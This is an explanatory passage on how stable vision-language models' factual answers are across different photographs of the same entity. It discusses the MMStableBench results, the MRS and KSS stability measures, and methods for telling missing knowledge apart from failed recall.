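More accurate models are not always more stable. Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate of the 15 models, but its average MRS was lower than that of Qwen3.5-9B. LLaVA-1.5-13B was much more accurate than Qwen3.5-0.8B but much less stable.

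Each model's overall accuracy hardly changed between conditions, but some individual answers did. Given a closer photograph of the same plant, LLaVA-1.5-13B changed its answer for the plant's family from Lamiaceae, which was correct, to Asteraceae. Given a more distant photograph of a windmill, Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer for the location from Canada to Norway. In four models that the researchers examined more closely, a new photograph changed only 3–7% of answers.

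The stability measures help identify answers that are likely to change. The researchers scored each correctly answered question on four of the changed conditions, then measured accuracy on the fifth. When questions were ranked by MRS, DeepSeek-VL-7B was 18 points more accurate on the most stable quarter than on the least stable quarter. With KSS, the gap was 13.5 points.

MRS seems to overstate the effect of reordering the options. LLaVA-1.5-13B's score of 0.452 suggests that its lead typically disappeared, yet its accuracy barely changed. Reordering changes which letter the model must give, so its internal state must change even if its knowledge does not. Shi and colleagues reply that MRS does not penalise this in itself, since InternVL3.5-38B scored 0.971 under the same change. They also found that leaving out the reordering condition changed the ranking of the models little.

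The benchmark probably understates how unstable models are on rarer facts. Its text filter kept only the best-known tenth of the candidates, and a model guessing among four options has a one-in-four chance of repeating a correct answer. INFOSEEK's human-written questions ask for obscure dates and measurements, which a model is less likely to recall reliably.

### Missing facts and failed access

A model that gives the right plant family for one photograph and the wrong one for another may know the fact but sometimes fail to recall it. MMStableBench supports this explanation, because its facts had already passed a text-based test. However, the smaller models may not know everything that others in their model family know.

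Recognition errors alone do not explain the problem either. For four models, the researchers kept only the questions where the model had picked the entity's correct name in all three photographs. A new photograph still changed 3.0–6.7% of the answers, about the same share as before. However, the models picked the name from a list, which is easier than producing it, so this check may overstate how securely some of them recognised the entity.

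Naming tests give similar evidence. Min and colleagues studied pictures that a model named correctly in only some attempts. They found that a distinctive clue raised the share of correct names by 7.2 percentage points even after the model had proposed a wrong name, so the model could sometimes recover a name it had just missed.

One correct answer in several attempts is much weaker evidence of knowledge on a multiple-choice question than on an open-ended one. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.75⁸). A model that has to write the name of an obscure church or the year it was built is very unlikely to guess correctly, so even an occasional correct answer suggests that it has stored the fact.

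*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) proposes a way to sort a model's errors. After removing questions that the model can answer without the picture, it tests whether the model can name the entity shown. If the model can, but still answers the factual question wrongly, the researchers ask again with the name in the question. A correct answer this time suggests that the model has the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. If the error persists, a missing fact is more likely but not proven, because a different wording might bring out the answer.

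Developers need this distinction to choose a remedy, since more training text will not help much with facts the model already stores. It matters less to people who rely on the answers, because a model that produces a fact for only some photographs is unreliable either way. Calderon and colleagues also require more than storage for a model to know a fact. It must reliably answer several questions about that fact, which no single question in OK-VQA, A-OKVQA or INFOSEEK can show.
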